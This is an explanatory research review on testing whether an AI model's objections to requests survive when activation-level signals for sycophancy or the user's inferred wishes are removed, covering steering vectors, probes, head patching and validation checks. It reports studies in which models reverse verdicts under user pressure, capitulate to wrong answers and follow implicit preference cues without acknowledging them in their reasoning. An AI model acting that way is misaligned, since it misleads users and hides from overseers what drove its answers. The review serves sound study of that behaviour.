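# Removing sycophancy and user-opinion signals to test whether an AI's objection survives

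## What the test asks about an AI's objection

A large language model is a program that writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast body of writing, then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. The assistant sometimes objects to a request, which means its answer expresses disagreement or advises the user not to go ahead. It may still comply afterwards. Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user seems to believe or want, at the expense of the model's own assessment.

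Researchers have mostly studied sycophancy as too much agreement, such as endorsing a user's wrong answer. The same tendency could also produce disagreement. To test whether it produced a particular objection, an experimenter can find the model's internal signals for sycophancy or the user's opinion, remove or reverse them while the model runs, and see whether the model still objects.

### How an objection can please

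An AI can object to a request and still give the user what they wanted. Someone who writes "I'm about to send this letter to my sister, tell me if I'm being awful" has asked for help with a letter but may be hoping to hear "don't send it". Other users make a dubious request to see whether the assistant has a conscience, and a model that detects this can produce the objection they are looking for.

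A sycophantic objection is one the model makes because it infers that the user wants it to object. An independent objection is one the model would still make if the facts were the same but it inferred that the user wanted something else. Here, "infers" means that some pattern in the model's internal numbers depends on cues about the user and affects what the model writes. The word implies nothing about experience or sincerity.

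Consider an invented case. A property manager asks an assistant to write a notice of a rent increase and to leave out the tenants' right to contest it. The tenants have thirty days to contest, and most of them will learn this from the notice or not at all. The assistant objects that the omission could cost people a right they hold. Now suppose that the manager's message comes in three versions, all with the same facts:

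- In the reluctant version the manager half hopes to be dissuaded: "I suppose that part has to go. It hasn't sat well with me all week."
- In the hurried version the manager just wants the notice done: "That part has to go. I need this finished by five."
- In the plain version the manager writes "That part has to go" and gives no hint either way.

Two causal paths can lead from the message to the objection, and the words that come out at the end may be identical.

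- Facts path: the tenants' right and its omission → the model's assessment of the request → objection
- Wish path: tone and hints in the message → what the model infers the manager wants → objection

The test tries to remove the effect of the user's inferred wish on the model's objection while leaving the effect of the facts intact. Let F be the facts, W the inferred wish and O the event that the model objects. The test measures P(O | F, do(W = w)), the probability of an objection when the experimenter sets the inferred wish to w rather than waiting for a message that happens to evoke it. The objection is independent if this probability is high both when w is "wants to be stopped" and when w is "wants it done". The probability is estimated as a rate over many runs because a model's output is partly random. If the manager's unease and the harm to the tenants are each enough to cause an objection,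 it still counts as independent because it would remain without the unease.

It is hard to change the opinion a user signals while keeping the facts unchanged. A manager who has been uneasy all week may know something about the building that the message leaves out, so the unease hints at what the manager wants and is also weak evidence about the case. A model that objects more readily when the manager sounds reluctant could be responding to that evidence. The line between responding to wishes and responding to evidence depends on what the experimenter counts as a fact.

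### Why developers would want to know

Some developers now ask their models for objections. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company intends its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to comply with a request "while honestly expressing disagreement or concerns about it". Claude may also decline as a "transparent conscientious objector", making clear that it is not helping. It may do either even when the request comes from Anthropic. The company also says it will develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement and will seek its feedback on major decisions that might affect it. This feedback is of little use if it changes to match what the person asking hopes to hear.

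Under the same document, Claude should work out what its users want, including goals they have not stated, avoid sycophancy, and behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. So a model that follows the document will rightly use some representation of the user's wishes in most conversations. In the tenant case, that representation may properly affect how gently the assistant words its objection or how much it explains, but it becomes a problem when it determines whether the assistant objects at all. Anthropic also writes that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", so an objection might reflect what the developer wants, and removing signals about the user would leave that influence in place.

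Models do object in practice, but some do so more than others. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models from different companies 100 prompts that told them to keep values out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task while openly objecting to the instruction on 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 5. Opus refused outright on 8, and GPT-5 on 16. The other four models refused once in total and never objected openly. These counts show that models differ in how they object, but not which path led to the objections.

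### Why rewriting the prompt is not enough

The obvious experiment is to send all three versions of the manager's message and compare the replies. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, ran a large experiment of this type on everyday advice. They asked each of 17 models 30 times whether each of 600 practices was good or bad, and kept the practices on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they opened a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict in about 5% of replies and Mistral-7B in about 56%. More capable models generally reversed less often.

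Across all the models, the reversal rate was also higher for workplace topics (32%) than for civic norms (14%). Jiang and colleagues speculate that models keep a judgment when it reflects a widely shared norm and reverse it when the matter sounds personal. The tenant notice has elements of both subjects, since it is an office task that affects other people's rights.

Comparing prompts is easy and should be done first, but it only varies what the user says, and a model can infer the user's wishes from much subtler cues. If "It hasn't sat well with me all week" is deleted, an apologetic phrase or an overlong explanation elsewhere in the message may still give the same impression. Models can also make assumptions without such cues. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, decoded what three open models assume about a user by default. The models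 assumed benign intent with high confidence and emotional neutrality with less. The study did not test whether they assume the user wants to be contradicted, but its finding suggests that when the manager gives no hint, the model may still assume something about what the manager wants.

Stated and inferred wishes may also take different forms inside the model. Holmov and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity, to recognize user attributes that users had stated or given an obvious cue to. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on attributes the models had inferred from natural conversation. Probes trained on the inferred attributes scored about 0.7 on the same natural conversations, so the models' activity did contain the information. An experimenter who looks for the manager's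 wish inside the model by having the manager state it could therefore miss the form the wish takes when the model infers it from tone.

A model's explanations don't reliably show whether it followed the user's preference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When they went along with a preference, all 15 acknowledged it in that reasoning less often if the cue was implicit than if it was explicit. Changing a user's cue from explicit to implicit raised the rate at which models followed it without acknowledging it by about five percentage points on average. The final reply also reveals little. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify sycophantic reversals from the reply alone, and the best one averaged an AUROC of 70%, where guessing scores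 50%. Their instructions had forbidden the models to mention the user's preference, which made the task harder, but models can also follow a preference without mentioning it in ordinary use.

### What there is to change inside the model

If the words do not settle the matter, a tester can directly set what the model infers the user wants, by changing the numbers from which it produces its words. As a model processes a message, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 8,192 entries. The model runs 80 layers in sequence, and each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. This shared vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given point are the model's activations there.

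Layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions into the current one. Information about the manager's bad week can reach the position where the model begins its reply only through these heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a small set of early heads carried a user's stated opinion to the last position of the prompt, where it biased the answer.

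A vector of 8,192 numbers can be pictured as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, and activations further along it go with more of some property, such as agreement with the user. Researchers get a direction either by subtracting the average activation of one set of examples from that of another or by training a probe, as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) explains. An intervention leaves the prompt unchanged but alters the activations while the model runs, and the rest of the computation uses the altered values. The experimenter can add a direction, remove the part of the activation that lies along it, or substitute an activation from another run.

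Jalal-Kamali tested an intervention on requests similar to the manager's. The prompts mildly conflicted with commonly trained values, for example by asking for a draft of a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of 100 such prompts with a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali used half of the prompts to compute a direction that separated these replies from the others, then removed it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the halves were swapped. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, so the drop came from removing that particular direction, not just from disturbing the model.

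This is good evidence that an intervention can affect how a model handles a value-laden request, but it does not separate the facts path from the wish path. A clarifying question is not yet an objection, and a direction that distinguishes one kind of reply from another probably lies after the two paths have joined. Removing a direction at that point would suppress an independent objection as readily as a sycophantic one. The test needs an earlier signal that carries information about the user.

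### What researchers have and have not tested

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole test, which means removing a sycophancy or user-opinion signal and then checking whether a principled objection survives. The nearest experiment is by Holmov and colleagues. They held harmful requests fixed and edited only the intent that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, attributed to the user. Shifting that intent from adversarial toward benign cut refusals from 98% to 62%. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did an edit to the user's inferred gender. So the intent the model attributes to a user can change whether it refuses the same request. Most of the refusals remained, which suggests that the request itself also contributes to them.

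The result does not apply directly to the property manager. A model that considers whether a user means harm is weighing a fact that bears on whether anyone should help, which a wish to be talked out of something does not. The edit also changed the model's whole picture of the user, not just its view of the user's intent. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the direction for benign intent nearly coincided with the directions for a user who trusts AI, tolerates its errors and talks in a friendly way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction.

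Other studies cover parts of the test. Chen and colleagues found that disabling the heads that carry a stated opinion substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact, but they measured sycophancy as agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also intervened on activations and measured how often a model agreed with users' assertions. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) had models judge whether an image showed something morally wrong, then voiced disagreement and counted how often the judgment flipped. That experiment used only conversation, without changing anything inside the models.

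Most of the evidence on interventions therefore comes from factual and opinion questions, and there is some reason to expect them to work less well on objections of principle. *Beacon* (2025) steered a model away from sycophantic answers and examined the remaining errors. Those from emotional framing fell from 7 of 15 to 2 of 11, but hedged and ideologically aligned sycophancy persisted, and the intervention seemed to work less well on abstract or worldview-oriented prompts. These counts are very small, but if the pattern is real, signals of the manager's unease would be easier to remove than signals of what the manager thinks landlords owe their tenants.

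## Extracting a sycophancy direction from paired examples

Researchers often find a sycophancy direction with contrastive activation addition (CAA). They write pairs of examples that differ in whether the answer is sycophantic, run the model on each example, and average the differences in its activations between the two examples in each pair. They can then add the resulting vector to the model's activations or remove it from them. The vector's meaning depends on how the pairs differ. In the usual pairs, the sycophantic answer is the one that agrees with the user, so testing objections requires pairs in which the sycophantic answer can be the objection.

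### How the averaging works

The extraction has four steps:

1. Write N questions in which a user reveals an opinion, and give each question two answers, one sycophantic and one not.
2. Run the model on each question followed by its sycophantic answer, then on the same question followed by the other answer. The model doesn't choose an answer here. It only processes text that already contains one.
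3. In every run, record the residual-stream activation at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
4. In each pair, subtract the non-sycophantic activation from the sycophantic one, then average the N differences.

As a formula:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(qᵢ, sᵢ) − h(qᵢ, nᵢ)]

Here qᵢ is the question in pair i, sᵢ is its sycophantic answer, and nᵢ is its non-sycophantic answer. The term h(q, a) is the activation recorded after the model has read question q followed by answer a.

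Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and an experimenter ran two pairs of examples through it. The user in pair 1 has a view about computer science research, and the user in pair 2 has a view about politics. Each question offers options (A) and (B). The sycophantic answer is (B) in pair 1 and (A) in pair 2.

| | Sycophantic answer | Non-sycophantic answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
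| Pair 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 2, 4) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Average | | | (3, 0, 0) |

The third number depends on the topic (4 for computer science, 0 for politics). It is the same in both halves of a pair, so subtraction removes it. The second number depends on the answer letter (2 for (A), 1 for (B)). Subtraction leaves a difference in this number, but averaging cancels it because the sycophantic answer is (A) in one pair and (B) in the other. Only the first number is consistently higher for sycophantic answers, so it is the only one that remains in the vector.

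If the sycophantic answer had been (A) in both pairs, the differences would have been (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0), which average to (3, 1, 0). Part of this vector would represent "the answer is A". In a real model, the individual numbers don't have such clear roles and the cancellation is only approximate, but any consistent difference between the two halves of the pairs still ends up in the vector, including differences the experimenter didn't intend.

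### The Llama 2 experiments

According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), CAA grew out of activation addition, a simpler method that subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another. The resulting vector includes every accidental difference between the two prompts. In a 2023 post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Nina Panickssery instead averaged over 5,000 pairs. She took them from a dataset Anthropic had published to measure sycophancy and ran them through the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

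In one of these pairs, the user, an MIT doctoral student named Alex Nguyen, says that private firms have too much influence over research on language processing and asks whether the model agrees. One half of the pair ends with "(A)", for agree, and the other with "(B)", for disagree. Panickssery recorded the activation at the last token. Subtracting the vector derived from these activations made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and adding it made the model less truthful. This was surprising because the pairs concerned opinions with no correct answer.

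Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) turned the recipe into a general method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They applied it to seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. For sycophancy, they used 1,000 pairs about language-processing research and politics, read the activation at the answer letter, and tested the vector on 50 held-out questions. They tried every layer, and the best were layer 13 and its neighbors in the smaller model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

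On multiple-choice questions, the measure of sycophancy was the probability that the model assigned to the letter of the sycophantic answer. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of each answer from 0 to 10.

| Model and measure | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, probability of the sycophantic letter | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 7B, probability of the sycophantic letter | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
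| 7B, rating of open-ended answers | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy on every measure. Adding it raised the open-ended ratings, though they stayed near the bottom of the scale. It also lowered the multiple-choice scores, which should have risen. The method worked much better on some other behaviors. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, subtracting the corresponding vector lowered the 13B model's score from 0.57 to 0.45, and adding it raised the score to 0.83.

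In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran the published sycophancy vector on both models and found the same split. Adding the vector lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score by 0.48 but raised judges' sycophancy ratings of open-ended answers by 1.11. The two scales are not comparable. An experimenter who had used only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the vector did not increase sycophancy.

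### Where to read the activations

Later researchers kept the averaging and changed what goes into it. One thing they changed was the token at which they read the activation.

Reading activations at the answer letter is convenient because the two halves of a pair differ only in that token, but the resulting direction may encode the letter instead of the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at this position always separated by letter, but separated by behavior only from about a third of the way through the layers. Gao and colleagues built vectors from NormBank, a collection of social norms, using activations read just before the model answered. In their prompts, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then changed the meanings to A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, without rebuilding the vectors. The vectors still pushed the model toward the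 old letters, by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, and pushed it slightly away from the intended meanings, by 0.33.

The letter effect almost vanished when Gao and colleagues read the activation at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. The effect also depended on the dataset. On a dataset of moral judgments about everyday actions, the vectors tracked the meaning of the answers better than their letters.

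Experimenters who keep the multiple-choice format can correct for the letter in two ways. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, made (A) the sycophantic option in exactly half of their items, so that the letter cancels as it does in the three-number example. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) rearranged the options so that both halves of each pair end in (A), which is the user's suggestion in one half and the correct answer in the other. Experimenters also need to check the letter's position. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), reading at a fixed position often picked up padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length, so the experimenters read at the closing parenthesis after the letter instead.

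Objections are written in sentences, so an experimenter can average the activations over the whole reply. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* with 100 pairs of full answers to users who had stated something false. In each pair, one answer endorsed the false belief and the other corrected it. The two answers differ in much more than sycophancy, including length, vocabulary and tone, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such an average does not show that they have found a direction specific to sycophancy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) averaged over replies that the model had written itself under two opposed sets of instructions, which at least keeps the experimenter's wording out of the replies.

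The remaining candidate is the last token of the prompt. The activation there reflects what the model has computed before it writes anything, so it cannot contain the wording of a reply. But the standard pairs, which share a prompt and differ only in the answer, don't work at this position. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the prompt cannot depend on the answer that follows. The difference between the two halves of a standard pair is therefore zero at that point, and an experimenter has to use pairs with different prompts instead.

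### What the two halves should differ in

The original pairs contrast agreeing with disagreeing on matters of opinion, so a vector from them may represent agreement of any kind, including with a user who is right. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a follow-up post on the chat model, Panickssery reported that subtracting the vector sometimes caused factual errors because the model also became more disagreeable.

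*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) and Sharma and colleagues contrast sycophantic answers with honest ones, which requires questions that have a correct answer. This ties the contrast to accuracy, but if the user is wrong in every pair, the sycophantic answer always agrees with the user and the honest one always disagrees, so the vector still includes agreement.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated sycophancy from agreement in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by including users who were right. A user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6. If the model agrees in both cases, only agreement with the false claim counts as sycophantic, so subtracting one case from the other can cancel out agreement itself. They kept only questions the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, because a model that doesn't know the answer may agree out of ignorance.

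The tenant notice has no reference answer, so an experimenter could instead use the model's own verdict on a plain version of the manager's message, one without hints. They could send this version many times and keep the case only if the model nearly always objects. Jiang and colleagues similarly kept only the everyday practices on which a model's verdict was stable.

Hassani and colleagues changed the contrast more radically, keeping the answer fixed and varying whether the user had stated a belief. CAA instead compares two answers while the belief is present. Each of their questions appears with and without the user's belief, followed by an answer that either fits or opposes that belief, which gives four forms. Because the answer's text is identical on both sides of the comparison, it cancels out, and the vector represents what the stated belief changed. That makes it closer to a user-opinion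 direction than to a sycophancy direction in the usual sense.

A related method compares a prompt with a damaged copy. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) identified the five tokens that contributed most to a model's answer, replaced them with padding and averaged the resulting differences over sycophantic replies. This would be risky for objections. The tokens that contribute most to an objection to the tenant notice might come from "It hasn't sat well with me", but they might equally be the ones that mention the tenants' right. If so, the vector would contain facts that the test has to preserve.

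### Pairs that fit an objection

An ordinary CAA pair for the tenant notice would use the hurried manager, who wants the job done. The sycophantic answer writes the notice without comment and the other answer objects, so the vector points from objecting toward complying. Subtracting it pushes the model to object, regardless of its reasons. If the model still objected after that intervention, the result would be uninformative, because the intervention itself favors objections.

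More elaborate data can have the same flaw. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) replaces pairs with seven graded versions of each reply, three more sycophantic than a neutral version and three less, to capture degrees of sycophancy that a pair misses. But the least sycophantic end is labeled "rejection", so a reply that objects because the user hoped for an objection doesn't fit naturally on the scale.

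Using only reluctant managers would reverse the problem. The sycophantic answer would then always be to object, so the vector would point toward objecting in general, including independent objections.

A better set holds the facts fixed and includes both kinds of manager and both kinds of reply. The two pairs below are invented, following the four-form design of Hassani and colleagues. The rest of the manager's message is the same throughout.

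| | Half in which the manager hopes to be stopped | Half in which the manager wants it done | Reply added to both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | "I suppose that part has to go. It hasn't sat well with me all week." | "That part has to go. I need this finished by five." | "I'd advise against leaving it out. Most of the tenants won't hear of it any other way." |
| Pair 2 | The same words as in pair 1 | The same words as in pair 1 | "Here is the notice with that part left out." |

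In pair 1 the identical objection gives the reluctant manager what they want and gives the hurried manager the opposite. In pair 2 the identical compliance does the reverse. Call the activations for pair 1 a (reluctant) and b (hurried), and those for pair 2 c (reluctant) and d (hurried). Two different directions follow from the same four texts:

- Wish direction: [(a + c) − (b + d)] / 2
- Pleasing direction: [(a + d) − (b + c)] / 2

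The wish direction compares reluctant managers with hurried ones. Each side has one objection and one compliant reply, so the effect of the reply cancels out. The pleasing direction compares replies that match the manager's wish with replies that don't. Each side again has one objection and one compliant reply, as well as one manager of each kind, so the effects of the reply and the wish both cancel out. CAA would give the pleasing direction if half of its users wanted to be contradicted, so existing datasets could be repaired by adding such users.

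The wish direction suits the test better because it is meant to capture the inferred wish that the test changes. It also works at the last token of the prompt, where the pleasing direction is zero because the reply hasn't been written yet. Another weakness of the pleasing direction is that an objection pleases the reluctant manager even if the model would have made it anyway.

One scenario is not enough to extract either vector. A wish direction extracted from this scenario alone would also contain unease, haste and a five o'clock deadline. An experimenter would need hundreds of scenarios in which people show the same wish in different ways. Some people would need to state the wish and others show it only through tone, because Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on stated attributes did poorly on inferred ones.

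### Checking that the direction is real

Averaging always produces a vector, even when the property has no consistent direction in the model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) showed in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* how misleading this can be. They studied capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one when the user objects.

Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B each answered trivia questions and then received one of four scripted challenges: simple doubt ("Are you sure?"), a claim of expertise, an emotional complaint, or a report that everyone else disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model kept its answer, flipped to a wrong one or abandoned the question. After a correct first answer, Qwen flipped in 41.8% of episodes and Llama in 43.1%. Simple doubt worked best on Qwen and the emotional complaint worked best on Llama, so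 a challenge that works well on one model may work poorly on another.

Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction that distinguished flips from holds. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last token of the prompt before the second answer. Models give up their answers more easily on some questions than on others, so they compared flips and holds within the same question and averaged those differences. In the half of the data they used for extraction, Qwen had 48 questions with at least one flip and one hold, and Llama had 40.

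To measure how well a direction separates the two outcomes, they scored each episode by the dot product of its activation with the direction, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. They summarized the scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, with ties counting as half. If two flips score 5 and 3 and two holds score 4 and 1, the flip scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

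Their protocol had four parts:

- **Question-level cross-validation.** They left out all the episodes of one question, computed the direction from the other questions and scored the episodes they had left out. They repeated this for every question. Leaving out single episodes would not have been enough, because episodes about the same question share most of their text.
- **Shuffled labels.** They swapped the flip and hold labels at random within each question and reran the whole procedure, 20 times in all. This shows what the method produces when there is nothing to find. A real direction had to beat the average of these runs by two standard deviations.
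- **A positive control.** They ran the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, between prompts with a challenge and prompts without one.
- **A preset pass mark.** Before seeing the results, they required a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.70.

A pilot with Qwen produced 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the same episodes used to compute it, and did nearly as well at every layer, but cross-validation on those episodes gave 0.53. With 1,536 numbers in each activation and only 52 episodes, a difference in averages can separate the examples it was computed from under almost any labeling. The AUROC on the episodes used to compute the direction fell as the sample grew to 355 episodes.

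| Full sample | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the episodes used for extraction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Best cross-validated AUROC | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Preset pass mark | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cross-validated AUROC of the positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. Qwen's direction barely beat the shuffled labels, and only at the best of its 28 layers, while Llama's did not beat them at all. The perfect control scores show that the procedure was not simply broken, but the control was easy because adding a challenge makes a prompt longer and changes its format. The shuffled labels give stronger evidence that the search was sensitive enough, since a cross-validated AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably cleared the thresholds.

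The failure does not invalidate the Llama 2 vectors. Panickssery and colleagues read their activations after the answer was already in the text, and they tested the effect on new questions. Aamir and Bin Adil asked whether a direction could predict what a model was about to do. That is harder, and closer to what an objection test needs, since the test has to detect the manager's wish before the model acts on it.

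The same checks apply to the tenant pairs. The reluctant, hurried and plain versions of the notice are near-copies, so an experimenter should leave them out together and test the direction on unrelated requests. The experimenter would shuffle the labels that record the managers' wishes. A control about as subtle as those wishes, such as whether the manager writes formally, would be more informative than an obvious one.

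Aamir and Bin Adil tested two small models on trivia, at one read-out position and with one way of computing a direction. They ran no causal intervention, because their rules allowed them to remove the direction from a running model only if the direction had passed testing. Their result therefore leaves open whether larger models have a usable direction, and whether the signal is easier to find in individual attention heads than in the residual stream.

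## Locating the user's opinion inside the model

The manager's unease can produce an objection only if the model represents that the manager would like to be stopped and that representation influences its reply. An experimenter can intervene on the model's representation of what the user thinks or wants, or on its tendency to go along with the user.

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* appears to locate the tendency to defer to users. In ten of eleven open models, sycophancy depended mainly on a single weight matrix in one multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Weakening the strongest pattern in that matrix cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs, which suggests that the matrix controls how much a model defers rather than storing what a particular user believes.

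The record is the better target for this test because changing it alters what the model infers about the manager and leaves the rest of the model to run as usual, as do(W = w) requires. Weakening the tendency changes how the model treats everything a user tells it, and in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) it also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. Researchers have also mostly identified the tendency from cases of agreement, so a sycophantic objection might not depend on it.

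### Separating the opinion from the answer

The model's internal record of the user's opinion is hard to isolate because a sycophantic answer matches that opinion. If the user says (B) and the model answers (B), a signal for (B) inside the model could represent the user's opinion or the model's answer. Chen and colleagues separated the two by running multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, in three forms. In their example, the correct answer is (D), Helium.

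| Run | What the prompt contains | Model's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question and its four choices | (D) | The model knows the answer |
| Deceptive | The same, plus "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is Hydrogen | (B) | The model follows the user |
| Label-swapped | No opinion, but Helium is now (B) and Hydrogen is (D) | (B) | The model still picks Helium |

The answer letter changes in both the deceptive and the label-swapped runs, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. A component that matters in both runs probably helps produce the answer, while one that matters only in the deceptive run probably carries the opinion.

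Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from science, medicine and engineering. They kept those that the model answered correctly without a user opinion, still answered correctly after every swap of labels or contents, and got wrong when the user named a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the user's wrong answer at least once on 32.8% of the questions that met the first two conditions.

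They then copied the activation at the last token of the plain run into one of the other runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back. The measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed answer. The normalized logit difference at layer l is:

score(l) = (Δ_patched(l) − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

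The target is the run that receives the copied activation. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run, which favors (D), and −2 in the deceptive run, which favors (B). If copying one layer's activation from the plain run into the deceptive run raises Δ to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the activation accounts for half of the change. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

In Llama-3.1-8B, copying into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the model retrieves its answer at about that point. Copying into the deceptive run began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same order, although Gemma retrieved its answer only from layer 28.

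Chen and colleagues also used the logit lens, which shows the answer a model would give if it stopped at a given layer. Each of the four answers stayed near 25% probability through layer 16, even in the deceptive run. So between layers 12 and 16 the opinion is already present and having an effect, but it has not yet made any answer more likely. If the manager's wish enters in the same way, an experimenter could remove it at those layers and let the model work out its reply from the facts.

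### Opinion heads

Only attention heads can bring the opinion to the last token, so Chen and colleagues next copied the output of one head at a time, out of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. A small group in the early layers, which they call opinion heads, had a strong effect in the deceptive run but not in the label-swapped run. Heads from layer 17 onward mattered in both runs, and their scores in the two runs correlated at 0.85, compared with 0.26 for the early heads.

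Probe results support this distinction between the opinion heads and the late heads. In the deceptive run, probes could clearly recover the user's wrong answer, but not the correct one, from the output of the opinion heads. The late heads represented whichever answer the model was about to give.

A few heads accounted for most of the effect. By design, Llama gave in on every question in the deceptive run. Copying the outputs of four opinion heads from the plain run cut that rate to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads, and copying the outputs of ten heads left rates of 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

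Chen and colleagues also ablated heads, setting their output to zero. Ablating a single head in Llama raised accuracy in the deceptive run by up to 44% and lowered plain accuracy by at most 6%. In Mistral and Gemma, ablating the best single head raised accuracy in the deceptive run by only 16% to 18%. Ablation is cruder than copying because it also removes anything else the head does, whereas copying from a matched run replaces only what the opinion changed.

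The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which the model resolves later. To test this, Chen and colleagues copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. Copying the outputs of late heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the second question. Copying those of opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, as expected if they carry a pointer that depends on its original context.

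This could make it hard to find a single user-opinion direction. Averaging over many scenarios only works if the signal means roughly the same thing in each, and a signal that points to "the option this user named" may mean something different each time. A wish to be stopped might be more uniform, but that is a guess.

Seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were also among the top ten in the base model, the version before assistant training. On average, the ten had more than twice as much effect in the trained assistant as in the base model, while the late heads had hardly changed. Assistant training therefore seems to amplify an existing channel for the user's opinion.

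### When the user only sounds doubtful

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of conveying an opinion and compared the early heads' scores with those from the original prompts.

| How the user's view appears | Correlation with the original setting | Heads shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion on a free-form trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
| An opinion given after the model's first answer | 0.73 | 8 |
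| A description of the preferred answer that shares no words with it | 0.86 | 8 |
| "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The opinion heads track more than a letter or a repeated word, because mostly the same heads responded in the third case, where the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

When the user expressed doubt without offering an alternative, some different heads mattered. The two sets of ten heads still shared four, far more than the average of about 0.2 expected for random sets from Llama's 544 heads up to layer 16. Probes could read the model's original correct answer from several of the pushback heads, which mattered only when the user expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues conclude that pushback heads suppress that answer, which allows the model to give a different one.

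"It hasn't sat well with me all week" falls between these cases. Like "Are you sure?", it doesn't say what the manager wants the model to do, but it also resembles an opinion, because unease about leaving something out suggests only one alternative. The manager speaks before the model has answered, so there is no earlier answer to suppress. The unease could therefore affect the reply through opinion heads, pushback heads or other heads.

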